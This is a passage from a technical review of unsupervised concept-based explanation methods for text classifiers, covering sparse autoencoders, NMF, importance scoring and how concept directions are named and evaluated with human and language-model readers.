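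The frequency limit also penalises directions that represent a whole class. AG News has four equally common classes, so a single "Sports" direction would be active in 25% of the articles. The SAE has to learn narrower concepts instead, such as separate ones for technology corporations and for cybersecurity and spam. But the limit penalises any common concept. Many film reviews mention the acting, for instance, so a direction for acting would have to be inactive for most of them, or the concept would have to be split across several directions.

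More seriously, the small classifier learns to imitate the original one without access to its remaining layers. It can therefore use any direction that predicts the class, including one that the original classifier doesn't use, such as praise for the acting in the toy example. HI-Concept runs every rebuilt embedding through the original classifier, and on most of the models that Le Bail and colleagues tested, removing one of HI-Concept's directions changed more predictions.

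### Class information without concept labels

The literature describes most of these methods as unsupervised. None of them needs concept labels, but several use information about classes:

| Method | What it uses besides the embeddings |
|---|---|
| PCA, SVD, ICA, plain SAE | Nothing |
| COCKATIEL | Predicted classes, to select the texts |
| ConceptSHAP | Class labels and the rest of the classifier |
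| HI-Concept | Predicted probabilities and the rest of the classifier |
| ClassifSAE | Predicted classes |

Predicted classes require no manual labelling, since the classifier produces them for any text. Using them makes sense when the aim is to explain predictions, but it also limits which directions the method can find. A direction for the writer's dialect, for example, might have no effect on the predicted class and so never appear in ClassifSAE's reserved group. An auditor who wants to know whether the classifier encodes dialect at all would do better with a plain SAE, or with labelled examples and a linear classifier.

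Even a plain SAE may need class information after it is trained. To compare their SAE with the other methods, Le Bail and colleagues had to reduce it to 20 directions, which they chose with a logistic regression trained after the SAE.

In *Breaking Free Transformer Models*, Tytarenko and Amin (2024) trained on the true classes. They replaced the classification head with one "concept operator" per class, a matrix that turns each token's embedding into a few numbers between −1 and 1. The model averages these numbers over the text, and a linear layer computes the class from all the operators' averages. An additional loss discourages the numbers from becoming identical.

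With two classes and three numbers per class, the method adds only 4,622 weights to BERT. In a test on hateful and offensive posts with BERT frozen, the operators reached 81.1% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for a standard linear head. But Tytarenko and Amin were mainly interested in accuracy and transfer to other data, and left interpreting the learned numbers to future work. Their model also doesn't explain an existing classifier, because it replaces the part that makes the decision.

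### Computing time

Le Bail and colleagues measured how long three of the methods took to train on AG News, using one Nvidia A100 GPU. The table gives the times in minutes.

| Classifier | ConceptSHAP | HI-Concept | ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (110 million parameters) | 9.2 | 10.9 | 2.6 |
| Pythia (1 billion) | 23.7 | 30.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 32.8 | 55.7 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 45.6 | 83.8 | 14.1 |

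ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept are slower to train than ClassifSAE because they run each rebuilt embedding through the rest of the classifier. HI-Concept does this again after removing concepts. ClassifSAE never loads the classifier during training, and its training time depends mainly on the length of the embedding. The difference in speed would be larger for directions from an earlier layer, since the slower methods would have to run more of the classifier.

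ClassifSAE saves this time by skipping the direct check against the classifier, which risks finding directions that don't affect the classifier's predictions. For a single explanation of BERT, it saves about eight minutes, which hardly justifies the risk. The saving matters more for a team comparing many layers, random seeds and numbers of concepts on a large model.

Factorisation also takes little compute. Poché and colleagues report that small runs with the INTERPRETO library take minutes on a consumer RTX 3080 graphics card, while large SAEs can take hours. Most of the run time goes to collecting embeddings and scoring the importance of concepts, not finding the directions.

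### Are concepts straight?

All of these methods represent a concept by one fixed vector. Most also assume that a text shows more of the concept the further its embedding lies along that vector. Yeh and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and the labelled methods that use CAVs share it. This assumption makes the explanations simple, because anyone can add a concept to an embedding or remove it and see how the score changes.

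But some concepts may not fit a single direction. Suppose, in a toy example, that reviews describing rude service openly have embeddings near (3, 0), reviews describing it sarcastically are near (0, 3), and reviews without rude service are near (1.5, 1.5). The last point is halfway between the other two, so its dot product with any direction is the average of theirs. No direction can therefore give both kinds of rude-service review a higher activation than the reviews without rude service.

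Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed concept activation regions in 2022, which handle such cases when labelled examples are available. The method trains a classifier whose boundary can be curved rather than straight, and the concept's examples may form several clusters within the region it marks out. The drawback is that the concept no longer has a single vector to add or subtract.

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, adapted a method that needs no concept labels from computer vision to language models. They collected the vectors of 100,000 tokens at each layer and used UMAP to compress each vector to 50 numbers while keeping similar tokens close together. They then used HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, to find dense groups of at least 50 tokens. Each group is a concept and can have any shape. A token can belong to a concept to some degree, or to no concept.

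In the median case, the clusters covered only 45% of the tokens. Coverage fell from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in late ones, which is where most explanations of text classifiers take their embeddings. Specht and colleagues used the clusters to compare layers and models. They studied general language models, not classifiers, and did not test whether a cluster affects a prediction. That test would be harder with clusters than with directions, because UMAP's compressed numbers cannot be converted exactly back into an embedding that g can process.

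So far, this work gives reason to doubt that every concept is a direction, but it doesn't provide another way to explain classifiers. A linear method might still capture the two kinds of review about rude service by returning one direction for each. The person who names the directions would then have to notice that both are about rude service.

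## Measuring how much each direction matters to each class

Many directions in a classifier's embeddings may not affect the class it predicts. In an example from Fel and colleagues, an image network may need a "grass" direction to represent a photograph of a St Bernard, but not to recognise the dog. Concept importance measures how much a direction contributes to a class score. Researchers compute it in several ways, which can give quite different results.

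### Directions that only accompany a class

The easiest approach is to check which class activates a direction most. Le Bail and colleagues do this to sort the directions of ClassifSAE. For each direction and class, they compute

relative activation = (mean activation in the class's texts) / (mean activation in all texts)

and assign the direction to the class with the highest value. This measures co-occurrence, which is weak evidence of influence. In the toy classifier, suppose that praise for the acting, the direction (1, 2), has a mean activation of 1.5 in positive reviews and 0.3 in negative ones. If the two classes are equally common, the relative activations are 1.67 and 0.33, so the direction is assigned to the positive class. Yet the toy classifier ignores it. The direction (0, 1) could have the same averages, and the assignment would then be worse than uninformative, because each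 unit of (0, 1) lowers the positive score by 1.

Le Bail and colleagues use the assignment only to organise the directions, and measure their influence separately by removing them. Kerrigan and colleagues also base the rankings in their visual tool on co-occurrence, and count only whether a direction is active, not how strongly.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how far co-occurrence and influence can diverge in four general language models, not classifiers. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a statistical method ranked the SAE directions by how their activations related to the probability of the right answer, "Turkish". Removing the top-ranked direction barely changed that probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

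They picked that example after seeing the results, but the pattern was general. They predicted the effect of removing a direction in two ways, from a regression of the output on the direction's activation and from the gradient. The gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the regression in only 17–35%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the regression, which used activations at the last token only. If a direction was never active there, the regression predicted no effect, and the researchers counted that as an error. An explanation based on a single CLS vector would not have this problem.

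The underlying difficulty is that texts produce only some of the possible combinations of activations. In an example from Guo and colleagues, two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A regression on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1, although changing that coordinate alone does not change the output. More texts would not help, but anyone with access to the model's weights can compute the gradient with respect to the first coordinate, which is zero.

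### Gradient times activation

The simplest measure of influence multiplies a direction's activation in a text, u_i, by the rate at which the logit of class k changes as that activation grows:

importance of direction i for class k = u_i · ∂g_k/∂u_i

The earlier review has an activation of 2 for a and 1 for b. The toy score rises by 2 for each unit of a and by 0.4 for each unit of b, so the contributions are 2·2 = 4 and 1·0.4 = 0.4. Adding the constant term of −1 gives the review's score, 4 + 0.4 − 1 = 3.4. Direction a accounts for 91% of the two contributions and b for 9%. TCAV uses only the gradient, which would be 2 for a and 0.4 for b in every review, including reviews where neither concept is present.

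The contributions add up exactly because the head is linear. Each direction adds a fixed amount to the logit regardless of the other directions, so removing direction a lowers the score by exactly 4. However, the sum is the score of the rebuilt embedding. If the directions don't rebuild the embedding perfectly, the missing part also affects the real score.

Fel and colleagues analysed other importance measures for the case where only a linear head follows the concepts. Occlusion, which removes one concept at a time and records the change in the logit, gives the same value as gradient times activation. Two more elaborate methods, integrated gradients and RISE, rank the concepts in the same order. The researchers proved that all four measures give the best possible results on three common faithfulness tests, including deletion curves. Two other measures return only the gradient. A third, VarGrad,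 uses the variance of the gradient, which is zero for every concept because the gradient is constant. For text classifiers split at the penultimate layer, Poché and colleagues chose gradient times activation because it is simple and fast.

Earlier in the network, the remaining layers are not linear, so the gradient describes only what happens close to the current embedding. Suppose the contribution of "rude service" to the negative logit rises from 0 to 4 as its activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays constant. In a review with an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, so the measure assigns "rude service" zero importance, even though removing the concept would lower the logit by 4. Integrated gradients avoids this mistake by averaging the gradient along the path from zero to the current activation. The gradient is 4 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 2,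 and multiplying by the activation gives the correct 4.

The gradient's accuracy depends on the size of the change. When Guo and colleagues added small amounts of a direction, the gradient predicted the effect almost perfectly. When they added as much as the direction's highest observed activation, the gradient still predicted the correct sign of the effect for nearly all directions. At five times that amount, the prediction was off by more than half for most directions.

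### First-order scores for SAE directions

A sparse autoencoder can have thousands of directions, and removing each one separately would require thousands of runs of the classifier for every text. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, use gradient times activation to avoid this. Their classifiers read discharge notes from intensive-care patients and predict whether the patient will die within 30 days. The SAE has 8,192 directions and processes every token, so the score of direction j adds up its effect over the tokens t of a note:

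A_j = Σ_t z_tj · (∇_t s · d_j)

Here z_tj is the activation at token t, d_j is the concept direction, and ∇_t s is the gradient of the logit s with respect to that token's embedding. A positive score means the concept pushes the prediction towards death. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all directions. Processing the test set took about six minutes on one GPU.

Mu and Chen use the logit because the probability hardly responds to small changes when a classifier is confident. In the toy review, if the probability of "positive" is the logistic function of the score, a score of 3.4 corresponds to a probability of 0.97. Gradient times activation for that probability puts the importance of *a* at only 0.13, but removing *a* would lower the score to −0.6 and the probability to 0.35, a drop of 0.61.

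Mu and Chen checked the approximation by removing directions one at a time in 30 test notes. For each note, they tested the 100 most active directions and the 100 with the largest scores, about 180 in total because the two groups overlapped. The rank correlation between the scores and the true changes in the logit averaged 0.976, but the average error was 38% of the effect's size. The scores are therefore reliable for ranking directions but give only rough estimates of how much each one matters. The sample excluded notes with a predicted probability below 0.05 or above 0.95, so the scores' accuracy for very confident predictions is unknown.

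Mu and Chen describe the concepts that push the prediction towards death as clinically plausible, and their main list includes palliative care (+0.18) and worsening lung disease (+0.15). But the highest positive score in the appendix's longer list, +0.21, belongs to a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds, which is usually a good sign. The language model that named the direction may have mislabelled it, or the classifier may have learned a quirk of how doctors write these notes, and an importance score cannot show which explanation is right.

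### Total Sobol indices

COCKATIEL doesn't use gradients. Jourdan and colleagues multiply each concept activation by a random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, rebuild the embedding and run the rest of the classifier. They repeat this many times and measure how much each concept's mask makes the output Y vary. The total Sobol index of concept i is

S_i = E[Var(Y | all masks except M_i)] / Var(Y)

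The numerator holds the other masks fixed, measures the variance caused by mask i alone, and averages this over many settings of the other masks. For the toy review, the output is

Y = 4·M_a + 0.4·M_b − 1

A number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, and multiplying it by 4 multiplies the variance by 16. The variances are therefore 16/12 for a and 0.16/12 for b, which gives a an index of 99% and b an index of 1%. Their shares by contribution were 91% and 9%. Both measures rank a first, but variance squares the effects, which makes the leading concept look more dominant.

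Using COCKATIEL, Jourdan and colleagues report that three concepts per class accounted for nearly all the importance in a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews, and that a single concept did in an LSTM, an older type of network. Squaring may explain part of this concentration. For example, if four concepts contribute 4, 2, 1 and 1, the top concept has half of the total contribution but 73% of the variance.

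Squaring also removes the sign. A concept that lowers the score by 4 gets the same index as one that raises it by 4, so a user has to check separately which way each concept moves the score.

The total index has the advantage of including interactions between concepts. Suppose two concepts raise the score only when they occur together, so that Y = M_1·M_2. Each concept then has a total index of 57%, and the two add up to more than 100% because both include the shared effect. The method also doesn't require a gradient, so it works even if the user can run the last part of the classifier but not differentiate it.

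The method needs many runs. Jourdan and colleagues use the Jansen estimator, which compares the outputs for pairs of masks that differ in only one concept. Fel and colleagues use 32 starting masks in their experiments. With 20 concepts, that many masks would require 32·(20 + 1) = 672 runs per text. These take little compute when only the head has to run, but much more if the embeddings come from an early layer.

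### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. ConceptSHAP, the method of Yeh and colleagues, uses them to divide completeness, the measure of how much of the classifier's accuracy a set of concepts can recover. With m concepts and completeness η, the importance of concept i is

s_i = Σ_S [|S|!·(m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

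where S runs over all sets of concepts that leave out i, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. This is the average rise in completeness when concept i joins, if the concepts join one at a time in random order. Yeh and colleagues also define a version that divides the credit separately for each class.

Shapley values can detect concepts that matter only in combination. In an example adapted from the same paper, a classifier calls a text positive if exactly one of two concepts is present, and each concept is present in half of the texts, independently of the other. Knowing one concept is no better than guessing, so its completeness is 0, while knowing both gives a completeness of 1. Whichever concept is added second therefore raises completeness from 0 to 1, and averaging over the two orders gives each concept a Shapley value of 0.5. TCAV would miss both concepts, because adding one raises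 the positive-class score when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present, so the TCAV score would be about 0.5.

However, ConceptSHAP can credit a direction just for co-occurring with a class. The network q, which rebuilds the embedding, can use any activation that predicts the class. If the coefficients of the three toy reviews from the NMF example serve as activations, direction a has activations of 2, 2 and 0, and direction b has activations of 0, 1 and 2. The classifier labels the first two reviews positive and the third negative, so either direction alone separates the classes. Given only b, for example, q could learn to return a negative embedding whenever the activation is 2. If the classifier's three labels are correct, each direction alone has a completeness of 1, and both get a Shapley value of 0.5. Yet b slightly raises the positive score in the toy classifier,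 so its high activation in the third review is not what makes that review negative.

The same formula can divide the logit of a single text among the directions, instead of the completeness of a whole dataset. With fixed directions and a linear head, it gives 4 and 0.4 again, because each direction adds the same amount to the logit regardless of the order in which the directions are added.

The other drawback is the amount of computation. Twenty concepts form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets, and the strict definition of completeness requires training q separately for each one. With more than a few concepts, the values can only be estimated from a sample of sets.

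### From one text to a class

Gradient times activation explains one text at a time. To describe a whole class, researchers pool the values from many texts, and the pooling rule can change which concept comes first. Suppose ten positive reviews have the following contributions to the positive score:

- "Good acting" adds 1 in every review.
- "Won an award" adds 4 in one review and is absent from the rest.
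- "Long film" adds 3 in five reviews and subtracts 3 in the other five.

| Pooling rule | Good acting | Won an award | Long film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all texts | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mean over texts where the concept is active | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Maximum | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Mean size, ignoring the sign | 1 | 0.4 | 3 |

The four rules rank the directions differently. (A concept like "long film" can change sign only if activations can be negative or the layers after the split are non-linear.) Mu and Chen use the second rule and Poché and colleagues use the third, taking the maximum over texts that the classifier assigns to the class. One unusual text is enough to put a concept at the top under the maximum, so the maximum is better for finding rare faults than for describing typical decisions. Le Bail and colleagues point out that averaging over all texts can instead undervalue a direction that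 is active in few texts but decisive in those, so they also report averages over only the texts where the direction is active.

A single number per class also doesn't show how often a concept matters. Fel and colleagues therefore compute two numbers from the importance of concepts in individual images. Prevalence is how often a concept is the most important one, and reliability is how often the classifier is right in those cases. In an image classifier's "lemon" class, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the classifier was right only 40% of the time. The same calculation would work for text, and it could help a developer find reviews where a classifier relies on a poor clue.

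With more than two classes, the contribution to one logit can also mislead. If a direction adds 4 to the Sports logit of a news article and 4 to every other logit, the probabilities don't change. To explain why the classifier chose Sports over World, we have to subtract the direction's contribution to World from its contribution to Sports.

### Overlapping directions

When directions overlap, as a and b do, there is more than one reasonable way to divide the credit. For the toy review, with its embedding of (2.6, 0.8), three rules give three answers:

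| Rule | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients that rebuild the embedding | 4 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Dot product with each direction | 5.2 | 0.88 | 6.08 |
| Average over both orders | 4.36 | 0.04 | 4.4 |

The first row contains the contributions calculated earlier. The second row defines activation as the dot product, which is 2.6 for a and 2.2 for b, and shows how much the score changes when the embedding's component along each direction is removed separately. The sum of these changes is too large because it counts the part the directions share twice. The third row uses Shapley values, which average each direction's contribution over both orders of adding them. If a is added first, it contributes 5.2, and adding b then changes the total by −0.8. If b is added first, it contributes 0.88, and a then adds 3.52. The averages are 4.36 for a and 0.04 for b.

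None of these rules is wrong, but b's share of the total ranges from 1% to 14% depending on which one is used. A direction's importance also depends on the other directions in the set. If the axis (0, 1) replaces b, rebuilding the same embedding takes 2.6 units of a. This raises a's contribution from 4 to 5.2, even though neither a nor the classifier has changed.

Near-duplicate directions can make an important concept rank too low. Suppose an SAE splits "rude service", which has a contribution of 4, into two almost identical directions with contributions of 2 each. Both then rank below an unrelated concept with a contribution of 3, and a user who reads only the top of the list could miss the most important concept. Adding up the contributions of directions that point almost the same way would restore the 4.

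## Naming the directions and checking that a reader can use them

An importance score can show that direction 12 pushes reviews towards the negative class, but not what direction 12 stands for. Methods without concept labels leave the human work until after the search, when a person has to name each direction. At a minute per direction, naming 20 directions from non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) would take 20 minutes. Naming all 6,144 directions in the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that Kerrigan and colleagues trained on a news classifier would take 102 hours.

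A wrong name can also make a faithful explanation misleading, because most readers see only the name. There are several ways to choose names, and each can mislead.

### Lists of words

The simplest way is to run single words through h and list those with the highest activation. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues list the top five, choosing from words that are common enough in the dataset. If a direction can have negative activations, they add the five lowest. One of their classifiers sorts short biographies into ten professions. NMF with 20 concepts gave lists like these:

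| Most activating words | Class the direction supports |
|---|---|
| attorneys, attorney, lawyers, lawyer, counsel | Attorney |
| dentistry, dentist, dental, tooth, teeth | Dentist |
| patel, bangalore, delhi, nagar, india | Dentist |
| faith, elizabeth, henry, kelly, london | Teacher |
| resolution, perception, globalization, welcome, impaction | Professor |

The first two directions are easy to name. The third is more interesting to an auditor because it suggests that Indian names and places make the classifier more likely to predict "dentist". Perhaps many of the dentists in the data work in India. Few people would have put this on a list of concepts to label. The last list has no obvious theme, and a user may name it something like "academic topics" without much evidence.

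Word lists can mislead because the embedding of a word on its own may differ from what the word contributes to a full text. Clauses embedded on their own can have the same problem, but to a lesser degree. A word list also cannot show a concept that only a combination of words expresses.

### Hiding one word at a time

COCKATIEL, the NMF method of Jourdan and colleagues, keeps each word in its sentence. It measures a direction's activation, masks one word and measures again:

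score of a word = activation with the word − activation without it

If "the waiter was rude" has an activation of 1.2, and masking "rude" lowers it to 0.3, then "rude" scores 0.9. The method colours each word according to the direction it affects most, with darker colours for larger effects. The researchers then name each direction by looking at the coloured words. They can also mask whole clauses.

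This method can miss words with similar meanings. In "the waiter was rude and dismissive", masking either "rude" or "dismissive" leaves the other in place, so the activation may hardly change, making both words look unimportant. Masking the whole clause avoids this problem but is less precise.

Overlapping directions cause a subtler error, because COCKATIEL fits each direction separately when it scores words. Suppose masking a word removes one unit of b from the toy review, changing its embedding from (2.6, 0.8) to (2, 0). The word has nothing to do with a, whose coefficient is 2 before and after. But when a is fitted alone, its activation falls from 2.6 to 2, so the word scores 0.6 for a. It scores 1 for b, so the colour is still right, but a user who looked only at the scores for a would find a word that doesn't belong there.

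Even with good highlights, a direction's name depends on who chooses it. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making the choice more objective with topic models, which are used to find themes in collections of words.

### Names from a language model

A language model can read the examples instead. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys this approach, which became popular after a 2023 OpenAI study. In that study, GPT-4 read texts that strongly activated a neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and described what the texts had in common. Researchers have since done the same for SAE directions. The descriptions are often too broad, and they can change with the prompt or the model that writes them.

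To check a description, researchers give it to a second language model, which uses it to predict the activations on other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In the OpenAI study, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or higher. Some low scores may be due to bad descriptions, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description would fit them. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may reflect the second model's skill at matching patterns, so it isn't conclusive evidence that a description is accurate.

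They consider it more rigorous to change the direction's activation and check whether the output changes as expected from the description. In a sentiment classifier, strengthening a direction called "rude service" should normally lower the positive score. If the score rises, either the name is wrong or the classifier has learned an unexpected association, and someone should reread the texts.

Poché and colleagues tried a cheaper way to use a language model, asking OpenAI's o1 for a list of likely concepts with example sentences for each. They then gave each direction the label whose sentences activated it most on average. The weakness of this method is that it labels every direction, even when no label on the list fits. If o1 had listed only professional topics for the biographies, the direction for Indian names would have been given one of those, perhaps dentistry, and the auditor would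 have missed the most interesting finding.

### Reading the examples

A person reading the examples can notice things that are missing from a word list, but the strongest examples are often unrepresentative. Kerrigan and colleagues show a direction whose strongest activations are all on text about nuclear weapons. Its weaker activations include text about troop deployments, an Israeli media report of an attack and a prime minister's return to politics. Another direction seems to represent the Space Shuttle, judging by its strongest examples, but it also responds more weakly to the verb "shuttled".

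A name based on the strongest examples can be too narrow. This matters especially when any activation counts as the concept being present, as in the tool SAEfarer. An explanation might then list "nuclear weapons" as a concept in an article about an election. SAEfarer lets users choose which range of activations to read and enter their own text to see whether the direction activates. Reading a sample from each range takes longer but gives a better idea of what the name should cover.

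### Choosing which directions to read

Nobody will read examples for all 6,144 directions, so SAEfarer ranks them by the predictions and errors they accompany. The user picks a predicted class and a true class. If the user picks "Business" and "Sci/Tech", the score of each direction is

(active articles predicted as Business that are really Sci/Tech) / (all articles where the direction is active)

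A direction that is active in 200 articles, 30 of which have this error, scores 15%. A direction active in one article scores 100% if that article has the error, so users should also check how often a direction is active, which SAEfarer displays next to its error rate. Users can also rank directions by correct predictions of one class or by errors of any kind. These rankings measure only co-occurrence, so they can help users decide what to read but can't show what caused the errors.

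Kerrigan and colleagues tested SAEfarer with five doctoral students who study interpretability or explainability. After a tutorial and some practice, each student spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier. They generally found the rankings helpful, and their ratings on a standard usability questionnaire averaged 79 out of 100. They also had several complaints:

- The snippets were too short. Some errors looked reasonable, but without the full article the students could not tell whether the classifier or the dataset's label was wrong.
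- Their own test texts did not always reproduce a direction's behaviour. Even a snippet copied from an example can get a different activation, because words outside the snippet affect it.
- The tool showed one direction at a time, while most of the students wanted to see every direction active in a text.
- Some directions had no clear meaning. One student thought the quality of the SAEs would limit the tool.

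The study collected opinions and did not measure whether the students named directions correctly or could predict the classifier's behaviour. It also doesn't show how well people without a background in SAEs would do.

### Comparing directions with marked passages

The beer-review experiment by Jourdan and colleagues is a more objective check, because people had marked the passages about four aspects of the beer in 994 reviews. The researchers compared COCKATIEL with ConRAT, which Antognini and Faltings introduced in *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021). ConRAT is a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. It picks out a snippet of the review for each concept and predicts the rating from the snippets. Both methods were trained on overall ratings, not on the marked passages.

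The table gives averages over the four aspects, in per cent, for the setting both papers call l = 20. Precision is the share of the selected text that people had marked, and recall is the share of the marked text that the method selected.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCKATIEL | 40.6 | 58.4 | 47.0 |
| ConRAT | 43.8 | 39.7 | 40.9 |

COCKATIEL finds more of the marked text but also selects more text that people hadn't marked. However, the COCKATIEL paper uses l for the number of concepts, while the ConRAT paper uses it for the number of words in each snippet. Antognini and Faltings trained ConRAT with ten concepts and kept the five that differed most. The table therefore compares 20 COCKATIEL concepts of any length with five ConRAT concepts of 20 words each.

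The length limit probably explains part of the difference in recall. For taste, ConRAT's precision was 56.5% and its recall 33.9%, so a 20-word snippet contained about 11 of the roughly 33 marked words in the review. Even a perfect snippet could have contained only about 60% of them, while COCKATIEL, which had no such limit, found 73.3%. The comparison is even less fair at l = 10, where ConRAT's snippets were ten words long. Its average F1 score was then 23.8, compared with 45.5 for COCKATIEL.

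COCKATIEL also has an advantage because Jourdan and colleagues used the same annotations to pick the best of 20 directions for each aspect and to score it. They did not use the annotations to find the directions. Some of the best direction's score will usually be due to chance, and choosing it on half of the reviews and testing it on the other half would have removed this advantage. Antognini and Faltings also used human judgement, since they matched concepts to aspects by hand, but they had only five concepts to choose from.

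The underlying classifiers also differ in accuracy. COCKATIEL explained a RoBERTa model with 95.2% accuracy, while ConRAT's accuracy was 91.4%. The two papers also used different cutoffs between good and bad ratings. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that COCKATIEL finds better concepts than ConRAT.

This test is better evidence that some of COCKATIEL's directions correspond to aspects people recognise. The average review has 184 words, of which about 18% are labelled "taste", so marking every word as "taste" would give a precision of about 18%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of about 30. COCKATIEL scored 48.4. However, Jourdan and colleagues point out that the test doesn't show how much the directions matter to the classifier.

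### What people recognise

Few researchers ask people to judge concept names. Feldhus and Kopf suggest that this is because such studies are expensive, directions with several meanings are hard to judge, and the field has focused on explanations for experts.

Antognini and Faltings showed crowdworkers a snippet with the rest of the review hidden and asked them to guess which of five aspects it described and whether the opinion was positive. Random guessing would get both right 10% of the time. The workers did better with ConRAT's snippets than with those of four other methods, even though those methods had learned from ratings of each aspect. Most errors concerned aroma and palate, perhaps because people confused them with taste. These were also the two aspects that COCKATIEL located least well, so they may be hard to separate by any method.

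Sun and colleagues tested whether the examples of a concept belong together. Participants were asked to pick the one case out of four that didn't fit, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers also used a language model to judge what share of the concepts had a clear meaning. The table compares their own method, ECO-Concept, with two post-hoc methods. Each cell gives the percentage of concepts with a clear meaning, then the percentage of times people found the odd one out.

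| Dataset | COCKATIEL | ConceptSHAP | ECO-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 55 / 63.3 | 35 / 48.3 | 85 / 75.0 |
| IMDB film reviews | 35 / 83.3 | 40 / 63.3 | 65 / 90.0 |
| AG News | 65 / 76.7 | 35 / 68.3 | 70 / 90.0 |
| Twitter | 50 / 85.0 | 80 / 85.0 | 60 / 86.7 |

A set of examples can be coherent without being easy to name. On IMDB, only seven of COCKATIEL's 20 concepts had a clear meaning, yet people found the odd one out 83.3% of the time. They may have noticed a difference in tone, such as one angry review among three enthusiastic ones, without being able to say what the concept was.

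Concepts with clear meanings can also duplicate each other. On the Twitter data, 16 of ConceptSHAP's 20 concepts had a clear meaning, but the language model counted only six distinct concepts, so much of the work of naming them would be redundant.

### Predicting the classifier

A good name should also help people predict what the classifier will do. Simulatability measures this as the share of texts for which a reader predicts the class the classifier chose, whether or not that class is correct.

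In the human study by Sun and colleagues, COCKATIEL raised people's accuracy more than ConceptSHAP did, by 15.9 percentage points versus 2.5 on beer reviews and 12.5 versus 7.5 on AG News. But people's average confidence on beer reviews fell from 4.52 without an explanation to 4.13 with COCKATIEL, which Sun and colleagues attribute to confusing explanations.

But the participants saw an explanation of the text whose class they had to predict. An explanation such as "this review shows strong approval" reveals the answer, even if the reader has learned nothing about the classifier. To find out whether explanations teach people how a classifier works, researchers would have to remove the explanations before the test.

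### A language model as the reader

*ConSim* does take the explanations away, but its readers are language models. Poché and colleagues divide each test into three phases:

1. The reader gets a description of the task and, in some versions, the main concepts for each class.
2. It may see 20 example texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each.
3. It predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts, without any explanations.

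The researchers randomly divide the 40 texts, half of which the classifier got wrong, between the second and third phases. A reader who always gave the true class would therefore match the classifier's prediction about half the time. The prompts include only concepts with at least 5% of the total importance for some class, and they represent importance with plus and minus signs because language models compare numbers badly.

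The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini as the reader in 24,560 settings and cost about $7. The four datasets were biographies, two sets of film reviews, and tweets labelled by emotion. The five classifiers were DistilBERT, T5, a version of each with non-negative embeddings, and Llama-3-8B. The researchers compared methods only when everything else in the setting was identical, and ranked each method by how many others it beat or tied. The table gives the ranks, with ties. "Raw coordinates" means treating each number in the embedding as a concept.

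| Explanation | All settings | DistilBERT, non-negative | T5, non-negative | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SAE | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| ICA | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Raw coordinates | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| No explanation | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| PCA | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| SVD | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

NMF came first overall, followed by SAEs and ICA. PCA and SVD ranked lower than giving the reader no explanation. NMF also came first in a smaller experiment with two Gemini models as readers. However, NMF could run on only two of the five classifiers, and on those two the raw coordinates ranked first and second. The ranks also don't show how large the differences were.

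Lists of five words worked better as names than labels from o1 with all three readers. On IMDB, the o1 labels ranked below giving the reader no explanation. The exception was T5, where the o1 labels ranked first. This comparison doesn't rule out good names from a language model, because *ConSim* didn't show o1 the texts that activated each direction. It matched the directions to a list of labels that o1 had written in advance.

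The explanations made no measurable difference when the prompts used real class names. When Poché and colleagues replaced names like "surgeon" with "Class_0", the explanations clearly helped. They suspect that with real names, GPT-4o-mini classified the texts itself. Explaining the individual examples as well did not help further once the reader had the main concepts for each class.

The main limitation is that no people took part. A long list of concepts can tire a person but not a language model, and a model may be able to interpret a word list that baffles a person. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that human readers might rank the methods differently. They also tested only penultimate-layer embeddings, and their SAEs lacked recent improvements, so SAEs may deserve a higher rank.

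### Explanations that give away the class names

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (two of whose authors also wrote *ConSim*) repeated the experiment in 2026 with newer language models as readers, and found problems with both kinds of prompt. With real class names, a reader that had seen no examples or explanations matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Since half of the test texts were classifier errors, the reader must have reproduced at least 40% of those errors. The language model and the classifier probably find the same texts confusing, so even a correct guess about an error doesn't prove the reader has learned how the classifier works.

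The content of the explanations also made surprisingly little difference to the reader's score. In one test with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, an SAE described the dentist class with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while SVD gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. The reader averaged 71.2% with either explanation.

Hiding the class names creates a different problem, because an explanation can then help the reader just by revealing them. The researchers added a dummy method whose only concepts are the class names, so its explanation of "Class_0" is "surgeon". This method gives no information about how the classifier works, yet it beat every real method, because the reader mainly needed to know which profession each number stood for. In the biography example from *ConSim*, the word lists for nine of the ten professions include the profession's name, so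 part of the gain with hidden names may come from the lists revealing those names.

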